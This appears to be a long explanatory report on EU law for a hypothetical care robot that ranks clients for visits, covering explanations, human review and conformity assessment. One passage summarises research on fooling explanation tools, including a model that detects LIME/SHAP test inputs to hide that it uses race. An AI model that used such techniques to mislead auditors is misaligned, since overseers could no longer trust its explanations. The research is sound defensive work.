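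While the company works only as the city's processor, it doesn't owe the client an explanation, but the city can't write one without the company's help. A carer can't reconstruct the reasons for a ranking if the software never stored them. The GDPR requires a processor to help the controller answer people's requests, as far as possible. Article 13 of the AI Act also requires a provider's instructions to describe, where applicable, the system's technical means of explaining its output. The company should build the explanation together with the ranking and test both before the sale.

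### A phone contract for ten euros a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the EU, is the leading case on how much a controller must explain. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, whom the judgment calls CK, a €10-a-month contract after the credit-assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet scored her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain the logic to her. The firm went to court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect.

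In October 2019 a federal court found that the firm had broken the GDPR. The firm had told CK that it gave equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her, which was not enough for her to understand her score. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the ruling but declined to do so, although the firm had told her nothing more. The score that the firm had disclosed to her was also misleading, because it indicated very good credit while the profile used to refuse her indicated the opposite.

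CK sued again, and the Viennese court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert said the firm should give her the data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the firm had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the firm's answer.

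The Court of Justice of the EU reasoned that people need an explanation in order to respond to a decision and contest it, so the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The controller has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" so that the person can tell which of their data it used. A complicated calculation does not excuse the controller from this duty. For a profile like CK's, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference between the score it had shown her and the one it had actually used.

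The important word for a designer is "actually", because a plausible account of what rankings of this kind usually consider is not enough, however readable it is. The judgment doesn't forbid formulas, so the city can attach one for a client's lawyer or adviser, as long as the letter makes sense without it.

A court in Sofia sent the Court of Justice the first questions about Article 86 of the AI Act in November 2024, in a dispute over charges that a phone company had calculated automatically. The dispute was a poor test of the article, which did not yet apply, and such charges are not on the Act's high-risk list. Consumer groups want the two rights to serve the same purpose. BEUC (2026), their European federation, says explanations under Article 86 must let people challenge a decision effectively.

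### Two kinds of confidentiality

The 2017 Charter protects the confidentiality of what a robot learns about people. Companies also treat their trade secrets as confidential. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Explaining a ranking can expose both kinds of information. A client's place depends on everyone else's, so a complete explanation of why she fell to 400th would reveal the illnesses of the people who overtook her and the weight the company gives each fact.

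After *Dun & Bradstreet*, a controller with this worry has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules this out, because a member state cannot fix the result of the balancing in advance.

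In return, the staff of data protection authorities are bound to secrecy during and after their term of office. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, the national authorities and the bodies that assess systems to protect trade secrets they receive in their work, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep them secure and delete them once they are no longer needed. These duties weaken a company's case for withholding documents from a regulator, but they don't determine what the city may tell a client.

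The procedure is sound but slow. CK got her answer from the Court of Justice more than five years after the federal court had ruled in her favour, and a client who has lost a weekly visit can't wait that long. The company and the city should therefore agree, before the purchase, on an explanation that contains no secrets. It can include the client's own data, the effect of each item and the score she needed, without revealing anything about her neighbours. The company can keep its source code and training methods secret. A competitor who collected a few of these explanations could work out the weights of a simple scoring rule, which would harm the company, though probably not much, since it sells robots.

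### How to write the explanation

Suppose the city ranks clients by a simple rule, as the section on traceability recommended, and gives the first 150 a second weekly visit. All figures are invented.

| Item | Points a month ago | Points now |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the last 30 days (30 points) | 30 | 0 |
| Missed pills in the last 21 days (5 points each) | 30 | 0 |
| Lives alone (10 points) | 10 | 10 |
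| Total | 70 | 10 |
| Place | 40th | 400th |

This week a client needed 38 points for the second visit. A bad explanation might read:

> Our AI system weighs many factors to give every client the right level of care. Your urgency score is now 10. This reflects your individual situation.

Every sentence in it may be true, but she can't tell from it what the robot recorded or whether the robot made a mistake. The formula, 30F + 5M + 10A, would be more precise but hardly more useful to her, since she would have to find out what the letters stand for and what total she needed.

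A good explanation covers the data used, how they affected the decision, which changes would have altered the result, and the explanation's own limits.

> From Monday a carer will visit you once a week instead of twice. The second visit goes to the first 150 clients in the robot's ranking. You were 400th, and our visit planner followed the ranking. The ranking used three facts: you live alone, your last fall was 36 days ago, and the robot recorded no missed pills in the last 21 days. A month ago you had 70 points: 30 for a recent fall, 30 for six missed pills and 10 for living alone. Now you have only the 10 for living alone. Falls stop counting after 30 days. You needed 38 points to keep the second visit, so either a fall in the last 30 days or six missed pills would have been enough. The robot counts a pill as taken when you remove it from the dispenser. It cannot detect whether you swallowed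 it, and how you feel was not part of the ranking. Please do not change how you take your medicine, but do ring us if something here is wrong or you need more help.

The letter includes the sentence about the visit planner because Article 86 requires the city to explain the system's role. If the planner had changed the order or looked at other records, the city would have to mention that in the letter too.

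The fourth paragraph of the letter is true, but a lonely client could read it as advice to skip her pills. Leaving it out would hide one of the two reasons for the cut. The warning at the end helps a little, but the rule itself is at fault because it takes company away from people who look after themselves. The city should give clients another way to ask for a visit. Writing such a letter before the robots go into use is an easy way to find faults like this one.

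A company will be most tempted to drop the section on limits. But the client is most likely to find an error there, because she knows whether she has been putting pills in a drawer and nobody at the city does.

### Can the explainer choose the reasons?

Because this rule adds up points, there is only one way to divide the drop of 60. With most trained models, there is more than one. For example, a ranking might give 60 points to clients who have both fallen and missed pills, and none to clients with only one of these problems. The client used to meet both conditions and now meets neither. If the company first removes the fall from her old record, the fall accounts for all 60 points and the pills for none. If it removes the pills first, the result is reversed.

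A common method, the Shapley value, averages each change's effect over the possible orders and assigns 30 points to each. This is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't show that either change alone would have caused the entire loss. A company free to choose its explanation might prefer to praise her for taking her pills rather than admit that it disregards falls after a month.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, in *Fairwashing* (2019), took models that treated groups unequally and searched for simple sets of rules that looked fair but produced similar decisions. They found some that closely matched the models and still looked fair. A company could present such rules as the reason for its decisions, and most people reading the explanation would have no way to object.

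Slack, Hilgard and colleagues deceived two popular explanation tools in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP make many altered copies of a case and measure how the model's answer changes. The copies often don't resemble real people, so a model can detect them. The team built a model that predicted reoffending from race alone for real defendants but switched to a harmless feature when it detected an altered copy. The tools then often reported the harmless feature as the main reason for the prediction.

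Both studies involve deliberate deception, which most companies will not attempt. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that explanations can fail even without deception when the explainer and the recipient have opposed interests. The explainer has to choose a method and its settings, and different choices give different reasons. The recipient can't check the choice without access to the model. An inspector who has that access can test the model directly and hardly needs the explanation.

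That is a strong argument against explaining an opaque ranking after the event, and it also counts against the method above if the company applies it carelessly. Several different changes would usually have altered a result, and an explainer can choose to mention only the flattering ones. A single change may also be unrealistic because it can bring about others, as Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan pointed out in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). For example, a client who moves in with her daughter no longer lives alone, but she will probably also miss fewer pills.

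The best reply is to use a ranking simple enough that the calculation itself can serve as the explanation. The letter above reports the points that set the order, so nobody had to guess at them later. The company can add two safeguards with little work. First, it can settle on one template for all clients before seeing any results, with a line for every input the ranking uses, so it can't choose reasons case by case. Second, it can test the claims in the letters. If a letter says that a recent fall would have let a client keep her second visit, software can change that entry in the stored record, run the ranking again and check whether she keeps the visit. If 300 randomly chosen letters all pass, the share of letters with a false claim is probably below 1%.

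The robot's language model may put the letter into simpler words or another language. But ordinary software should fill in the facts, because a model's written reasons can omit what influenced a result.

Some systems will remain too complex to explain exactly. An approximate explanation of their decisions is still useful if the city labels it as approximate, since it may reveal a wrong date or a mix-up with another client. It should not count as proof that the ranking is fair, because a regulator needs access to the log and the system to establish that.

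### How the Data Omnibus would limit access requests

A client who wants an explanation under the GDPR usually starts with an access request under Article 15. The city may refuse, or charge a fee, only if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Her motive does not matter. In October 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand a free first copy of his dental records even though he wanted them for a claim against his dentist.

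The Commission's proposal would let a controller refuse a request or charge for it when someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The controller would need less proof to show that a request is excessive than to show that it is unfounded, and could treat very broad requests as excessive.

The European Trade Union Institute, a research centre linked to Europe's trade unions, tested the proposal on four workplace disputes that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes the study, by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec. In one dispute, six Uber drivers asked the company for their data and for information on how it matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian competitor, brought a similar case. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court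 of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and to explain some of their automated decisions.

The two researchers argue that, under the new wording, a platform could reply that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might then have to narrow their requests, fight refusals or pay a lawyer to obtain information that the employer already holds. The study is a thought experiment by an institute with a clear position, and nobody can know how the Amsterdam judges would have applied a rule that did not exist. But its central point is hard to dispute, because people who suspect unfair treatment rarely have evidence until they see the records.

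In *Making GDPR access rights workable in practice, reducing the burden on undertakings* (2026), the German employers' confederation BDA complains of employees who demand years of data during a dispute, then offer to drop the request in exchange for a higher severance payment. Small firms in particular lack the staff to search old mailboxes. BDA wants employees to show how a request serves the protection of their data, and it wants to exclude emails they wrote or received themselves from access requests. It also considers a request abusive if it is meant to get around the rules on who must prove what in a civil case, which would cover much of what the Uber drivers did.

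The member states give broader reasons. Ireland's Europe minister, Thomas Byrne, said the October agreement would cut compliance costs and help competitiveness, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. On access requests, the governments seem to have moved away from the Commission's position. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft from June, would treat a request as excessive if the controller can demonstrate an "abusive intention", such as when a person offers to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. The draft also says that repeated requests are not automatically excessive. The October position still contains changes on "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*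 (2026).

Abusive intention is the better test. The EU's data protection bodies also recommended it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A test of purpose would be easy to evade, as Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out, because controllers cannot know what a person is thinking and anyone can state that their purpose is data protection. It would mostly catch honest people who admit that they want to complain. The June draft still has a weakness, because its examples of abuse include requests made with the intention of adversely affecting a judicial procedure. A city facing a lawsuit over a late visit could try to apply that phrase to a client's request.

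In Parliament, a joint draft report of June 2026 largely keeps the safeguards on people's data rights and automated decisions that an earlier parliamentary text proposed, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

The danger is smaller for the client who lost a visit than for the drivers, because she wants to understand and contest a decision about her, and the Court of Justice has already linked the right to an explanation to that purpose. Article 86 of the AI Act does not make the right depend on a person's motive, although the city might reply that the GDPR already covers her case.

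Designers can also remove much of the burden that employers complain about. If staff need six hours to collect a client's records by hand, 50 requests a year take 300 hours. If the robot's software can assemble the same records and the letter in ten minutes, the total falls to just over eight hours.

Articles 13 to 15 of the GDPR have bound controllers, including the city, since 25 May 2018. Article 78 of the AI Act has bound authorities since 2 August 2025. Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, binds deployers and was originally due to start on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). The AI Omnibus appears to have left that date unchanged, but the rules that make the care robot's ranking high-risk start on 2 December 2027, so the right probably has no practical effect before then, or until later for a system already on the market. The duty in Article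 26 to tell clients about the system's use also starts on 2 December 2027. As the city's processor, the company has had to help it answer GDPR requests since 2018, and as the system's provider it will have to supply instructions for interpreting the ranking from December 2027. The Charter also asks for tools that explain a robot's behaviour to its users, but following it remains voluntary.

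## Giving people human review and a way to contest

The client who lost her second weekly visit was asked by letter to ring if something was wrong. Suppose she rings and admits that she has been putting her pills in a drawer. Her call helps only if somebody can check what she says and restore the visit. Due process therefore adds four things to an explanation: notice of the decision in time to respond, a chance to answer, a reviewer with the power to change the result, and a remedy if the decision was wrong.

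EU law now contains most of these pieces, but they are scattered over several laws that protect different people.

### When a machine may decide alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about individuals that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects or significantly affect the person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Losing a carer's visit probably counts as a significant effect, since the EU data protection authorities' *Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* (2018) give access to health services as an example.

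A controller may let a machine take such a decision only on one of three grounds:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

If the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the controller relies on a law, that law sets the safeguards.

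The care robot's ranking uses health data, such as falls and missed pills. The legal ground that lets the city process this data for social care does not cover fully automated decisions. A fully automated decision would need either the clients' explicit consent, which is a poor basis when they depend on the service, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Unless its country has passed a suitable law, the city needs a person to decide who loses a visit.

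### Why "advisory" is not a defence

Many companies describe their systems as advisory, so that the customer's staff appear to make the decision. The Court of Justice of the EU limited this defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who could not get a loan because of her score asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA gave her general information about the data and treated the rest as secret, according to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

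The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the law firm TLT, the deciding fact was that the bank refused the loan "in almost all cases" after a poor score. Otherwise people would have been left without protection, because the agency could say that it decided nothing and the bank could say that it did not know how the score worked. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* explains that this prohibition applies even if nobody invokes it.

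A designer therefore has to look at what customers do with an output, whatever the manual calls it. Suppose the city's visit planners accept 49 of every 50 cuts that the ranking proposes. They could be agreeing in "almost all cases" because the ranking is very accurate, so what they do before they agree is better evidence. Under the 2018 guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test and found that Uber's staff had played hardly more than a symbolic part in closing some drivers' accounts. Foodinho also failed to persuade the Italian authority by pointing to 198 manual changes in a week.

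SCHUFA was the controller of its scores, but the care robot's company is only the city's processor. The city is therefore responsible for both the ranking and the cut. If the company began selling urgency scores to insurers as its own service, it would need its own legal ground under Article 22.

Once a person is genuinely involved in a decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the client loses her right under it to demand human intervention and contest the result. A planner who spends a few minutes on each file may be involved enough to remove that right and still miss the pills in the drawer. Clients of a public service can usually turn to national administrative law, which generally gives people a hearing and an appeal, but a client of a private care company may have only the complaints procedure in her contract. The city should therefore offer a review whether or not Article 22 requires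 one.

### How the Data Omnibus would rewrite Article 22

At present, people have the right "not to be subject to" a solely automated decision unless one of the three grounds applies. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 would reword the rule so that a decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only where one of the grounds applies. It would also let controllers rely on a contract even if a human could have taken the decision. The 2018 guidelines are stricter, since they do not treat automation as necessary if an effective and less intrusive method exists.

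The Commission says the change would increase legal certainty. Companies that support it want to be sure that, for instance, an online lender can approve loans automatically without first proving that no employee could make the decision.

AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is abandoning the general ban on automated decisions and making them easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also sees the proposal as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Turki reports that the Commission proposed the package without a full impact assessment. The Commission therefore offered little evidence of how many more people would face such decisions.

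The critics are only partly right about the ban, because a rule that permits something "only where" certain conditions are met still forbids it in all other cases. But courts usually interpret exceptions to a right narrowly, and they might read the conditions of a permission more generously. The wording on contracts would make a bigger practical difference, because controllers would no longer have to explain why a person could not make the decision.

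The member states have moved back towards the current text. In April 2026, the Council presidency said in an explanatory note that its compromise preserved both the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of Article 22 (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, 2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) had welcomed an earlier version for removing the Commission's new structure. The Council of the EU's draft of 21 May (2026) restored the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but a recital still says that a controller may automate a contractual decision that a human could also take.

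This compromise is also open to criticism from supporters of reform. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026), which favours reform, complains that the Council is trimming the law's articles, lengthening its recitals and leaving regulators more power to interpret the law. The complaint fits Article 22, since an article would give a lender more certainty than a recital. White's summary of the position that governments agreed in October mentions no change to Article 22, so the May draft is the best available guide to what they want.

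Neither version would help the city much, because the city does not rely on a contract and both versions keep the stricter rule on health data. The May draft could matter more to the company because it would extend the duty of data protection by design to processors. That duty includes building in safeguards for people's rights, so the company might have to provide a way to contest decisions as part of its own service.

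### What providers must build for human overseers

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider builds the necessary measures into the system where this is technically feasible and tells the deployer which others to take. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly;
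- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe state.

Under Article 26, the city must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A visit planner who can see the ranking but needs a manager's permission to change it lacks that authority.

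Article 14 also requires oversight to fit the system's level of autonomy, but the Act provides no scale for this. For the care service, one could look like this:

| What the system does without asking | What overseers need |
|---|---|
| Puts clients in order; a planner decides on visits | The data behind each place, and an easy way to change the order |
| Cuts visits unless somebody objects | An alert, a waiting period and a button that restores the visit |
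| Cuts visits, rebooks carers and informs relatives | A limit on changes per week, approval for anything above it, and a way to undo every step together |

In the last row, the planner has already sent the client's carer elsewhere and told her daughter about the new timetable, so a reversal has to correct both as well as restore the client's place in the ranking. The more tools an AI agent can use, the more places a reversal has to reach. The company can build such a reversal only if the log connects all the steps of a task.

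Awareness of automation bias is hard to enforce. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that nobody can show a reviewer was biased without knowing what an unbiased decision would have been. The reviewer can check the system's accuracy against the performance the provider promised. But Article 14 also protects fundamental rights, and it is unclear whether a reviewer must accept the provider's idea of fairness. In the care service, a nurse might think a lonely client deserves a visit even though the ranking gives few points for living alone. If she accepts the cut, nobody can easily tell whether she trusted the machine too much or agreed with it. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony seems to be the only workable way to prove such bias.

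Article 14 also gives its oversight tools to the city's staff rather than the client. She can complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act and ask for an explanation, but the Act gives her no right to have the overseer look at her case again.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, comes closer to full due process. It covers people who work through platforms such as Uber, and its review rules apply to decisions that an automated system takes or supports. Workers therefore keep their right to a review even when a human is involved in the decision, whereas human involvement can remove that right under Article 22 of the GDPR.

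A platform must explain such decisions and name a contact person the worker can discuss them with. If it suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day this takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must give a precise, reasoned answer within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, or take another decision that does similar harm.

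The directive also requires platforms to have enough trained reviewers with the authority to override the system, and forbids platforms from dismissing or disciplining them for overriding it. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how their automated systems affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so they depend on that national law. In a country that is late, workers can still rely on the GDPR, and national courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. A platform that operates in several countries has to check the law in each.

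The directive doesn't apply to the care robot's clients, but the city could copy its review rules into the service's terms. The city would need to shorten the two-week deadline, since a client may miss two visits in that time.

### Do human reviewers catch mistakes?

These laws assume that a person who checks a machine's output will notice when it is wrong. Gaudeul, Arrigoni, Charisi and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, tested this in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). They asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between candidates for jobs or loans with the help of AI recommendations. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent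 the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices were less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation.

The study used invented job and loan cases, but it is still close to the situation of a visit planner, who sees a recommendation on a screen and has a budget to protect.

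Experience reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group classified about 80% of the scans correctly, and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

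People may follow an AI system's recommendations even when the system is strongly biased. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and Caliskan asked 528 people to select job applicants. Without AI, or with a neutral system, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When a system favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases.

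Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused tens of thousands of people of fraud, and many notices went to addresses or online accounts that people no longer used. The agency later found that about 85% of the accusations the software had made alone were wrong, and that even when staff had played some part, 44% were wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap does not measure exactly what the staff contributed.

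In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found more encouraging evidence at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given staff wrong risk scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Unlike most participants in experiments, they had information of their own, including what the caller had told them. A reviewer given only the data the system used has little chance of finding an error in that data.

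In a 2025 TechDispatch paper on human oversight, the European Data Protection Supervisor warned against assuming that a system is safe because a person oversees it. Nominal oversight can create false confidence and leave the operator to take the blame.

### Can better design rescue human review?

Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that oversight can work, but that the overseer needs the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. These conditions explain several of the failures above. The Italian and German professionals had the power to reject a recommendation, but many did not have suitable intentions. Even with a good screen, a tired planner at the end of a long list lacks self-control in this sense.

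Designers can improve some of these conditions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of slowing people down in an experiment where 199 participants chose healthier ingredients with an AI system's help. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but they did not eliminate it, and people liked the most effective methods least. The city's planners could likewise record their own view of a client before they see the ranking's proposal.

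Software can also help find doubtful cases. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that searches for inputs very similar to a person's own but with a very different result. For the care robot, it might find that a client whose last fall was 36 days ago would have kept her visit if she had fallen a week later. This doesn't prove that cutting the visit was wrong, but it gives the reviewer a reason to examine that decision.

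Ben Green doubts that such improvements are enough. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and found that most relied on people to do things that research suggests they cannot do well. Such policies can make a faulty system look acceptable. He wants public bodies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and then that the proposed oversight works, before they use it.

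Green's order of work is the right one for the ranking. The experiments show that reviewers can improve with a better task, more time and information of their own, but none shows that reviewers can be relied on to correct a bad system. The city should test its reviewers as the company tests its software, and should not buy a ranking that is acceptable only if the reviewers are excellent.

Affected people can supply information that no reviewer has. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller, Kortuem and Doorn, 2023) therefore argues that designers should plan for disputes from the start. Its framework includes channels for requesting human review and tools that let outsiders examine a system. A telephone number on a letter may help the client with the pills in her drawer more than another hour of review would.

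### Fifty cuts a week

Suppose the ranking leads to 50 proposed cuts a week and the city pays for ten hours of review. Reviewers then have 12 minutes for each case, enough to read the file and perhaps telephone the client. If the service grows tenfold and the city hires no more reviewers, they have 72 seconds for each of the 500 cases.

If 5 of the 50 weekly cuts are wrong and the reviewers catch 40% of those errors, they stop two and let three through, which adds up to 156 wrong cuts a year. The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

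| Change | Wrong cuts left each week | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 156 |
| Reviewers catch 80% instead of 40% | 1 | 52 |
| The ranking makes half as many mistakes | 1.5 | 78 |
| Both | 0.5 | 26 |

Appeals help only the clients who make them. If a quarter of the 156 clients object and all of them succeed, 117 wrong cuts still stand. Clients who are confused, ill or afraid of annoying the service may be the least likely to object. The city therefore needs to review every cut before it takes effect, as well as hear appeals.

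The number of reversals is a poor measure of success. If the reviewers also overturn one in ten of the 45 correct cuts, they reverse between six and seven cuts a week, of which only two were wrong. To measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, the city can add two test cases a week with known mistakes, based on old files so that no real client is at risk. If the reviewers caught the mistakes in 42 of the 104 test cases in a year, their true detection rate would probably lie between 31% and 50%.

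The simplest protection against overload is a rule that no cut takes effect until somebody has reviewed it. If reviewers can check 50 cuts properly, the software releases 50 and the rest wait. The city keeps paying for visits while cuts await review, so it has a reason to hire more reviewers. But visits are limited, so each delayed cut may keep a newly urgent client waiting. If the city holds 50 cuts for a week and starts 50 new visits, it has to provide 50 extra visits. A city that cannot afford this needs at least a small reserve of visits for clients who have just fallen.

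### A design checklist

The company and the city can divide the work as follows.

| Step | What the company builds | What the city does |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A letter with the reasons, the date of the change and a telephone number | Posts it, has the robot read it aloud, and informs a relative if the client agrees |
| Pause before effect | Software that keeps the visit for seven days, and for longer if the client objects | Holds visits in reserve for urgent new cases |
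| File for the reviewer | The data used, their sources and any gaps, with the ranking's proposal shown last | Adds the carer's notes and the client's answer |
| Authority to reverse | One action that restores the visit and undoes the steps that followed | Appoints trained reviewers, gives them time and protects them from pressure to save money |
| Record of outcomes | A log of each proposal, the reviewer's decision and the time spent | Makes up missed visits, tests its reviewers and has the rule changed when a mistake recurs |

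The client who put her pills in a drawer would learn of the cut a week before it happened. She could tell a reviewer what the dispenser had not detected, and she would keep her visit while the reviewer checked. If several clients reported the same thing, the city would know that the way the robot counts pills was at fault.

Article 22 of the GDPR has bound controllers, including the city, since 25 May 2018, and its wording will stay the same unless Parliament and the member states agree to change it. From 2 December 2027, Article 14 of the AI Act will bind the provider of the care robot's ranking and the city will have to appoint capable overseers, subject to the exemption for systems already on the market. Member states had to apply the Platform Work Directive's review rules to platforms through national law from 2 December 2026. The Charter's call for due process remains voluntary, and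 no EU law gives the robot's clients the whole checklist, so the city has to promise the rest in its own terms of service and require the necessary functions in its contract with the company.

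## Proving compliance and answering for harm

From December 2027, the company will have to show that the care robot's ranking meets the AI Act's requirements. For a ranking of this kind, nobody outside the company has to check the evidence before the sale.

### From design file to sale

The company starts with technical documentation, a file that describes how the system works, which data it was built on, how engineers tested it and how people can oversee it. The company must prepare this file before selling the system and keep it for ten years. It also needs a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing, changing and repairing its products, with a named person responsible for each. In the conformity assessment, the company checks the system, the file and the procedures against the Act's requirements. If all three comply, the company signs a declaration,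 adds the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database.

| Step | Who does it | What outsiders check |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Company | An authority can demand the file at any time |
| Quality management | Company | Nobody has to certify it for the ranking |
| Conformity assessment | Company, for the ranking | An independent body assesses some biometric systems, and machines whose safety depends on self-evolving behaviour |
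| Registration | Company for the system, city for its use | Anyone can read most entries |
| Monitoring after sale | Company, with data from the city | Authorities receive reports of serious incidents |
| Fundamental-rights assessment | City | An authority receives the results but does not have to approve them |

Article 27 requires public bodies and some private firms to take the last step. Before the city uses the ranking, it must describe how it will use the ranking, which groups of people the ranking could harm and how, who will oversee it, and where people can complain. The city can reuse parts of its GDPR impact assessment, but it must add the risk that a client may suffer from losing visits even if the robot handles her data perfectly.

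Self-assessment has practical advantages, since the company knows its system best and independent assessors are scarce. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the high-risk rules partly because national assessment arrangements were set up late. But a company that misunderstands a requirement will probably misunderstand it again when it checks its own work, so inspections after the sale are important. If an authority inspects a random 2% of systems each year, a faulty one has about a 90% chance of escaping inspection for five years.

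The more autonomous a system is, the less a single assessment before the sale reveals about it. Article 72 therefore requires the provider to collect data on the system's performance throughout its life and, where relevant, to analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. The company's repeated tests of the ranking results for each group can be part of this monitoring.

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. Spread over 1,000 robots, that is about €24 to €40 per robot, but a firm that sells only ten would find the cost much harder to bear.

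### How a technical standard becomes proof

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy without giving a number or a test. Harmonised standards are meant to supply such details. The Commission requests them from European standards organisations, reviews the results and publishes references to the ones it accepts in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard's reference is published, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements it covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A provider may choose another method, but must then show that it is good enough.

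Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21. They missed a deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. It also ruled out using ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management, to meet the quality management requirement, because its concept of risk is fundamentally different from the AI Act's. An organisation following the standard looks largely at risks to its own goals, whereas the Act addresses harm to people.

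In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a delayed standard if the public consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls the measure exceptional and temporary. If the vote were skipped, comments from the consultation would have to wait for the standard's next version. Companies would get a usable text sooner but might have to follow one with known faults.

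Only one AI standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has legal effect so far. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. In July, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed draft standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as open for consultation. Danish Standards expected the drafts on bias and data quality to follow in September. All of these were still unfinished in late October.

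The company can therefore follow EN 18286 and be presumed to have suitable quality management procedures. It cannot yet rely on a similar standard to show that its ranking is accurate or its logs are adequate. The Commission could write "common specifications" itself if the standards fail, but in February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance instead.

### Are private committees deciding questions of rights?

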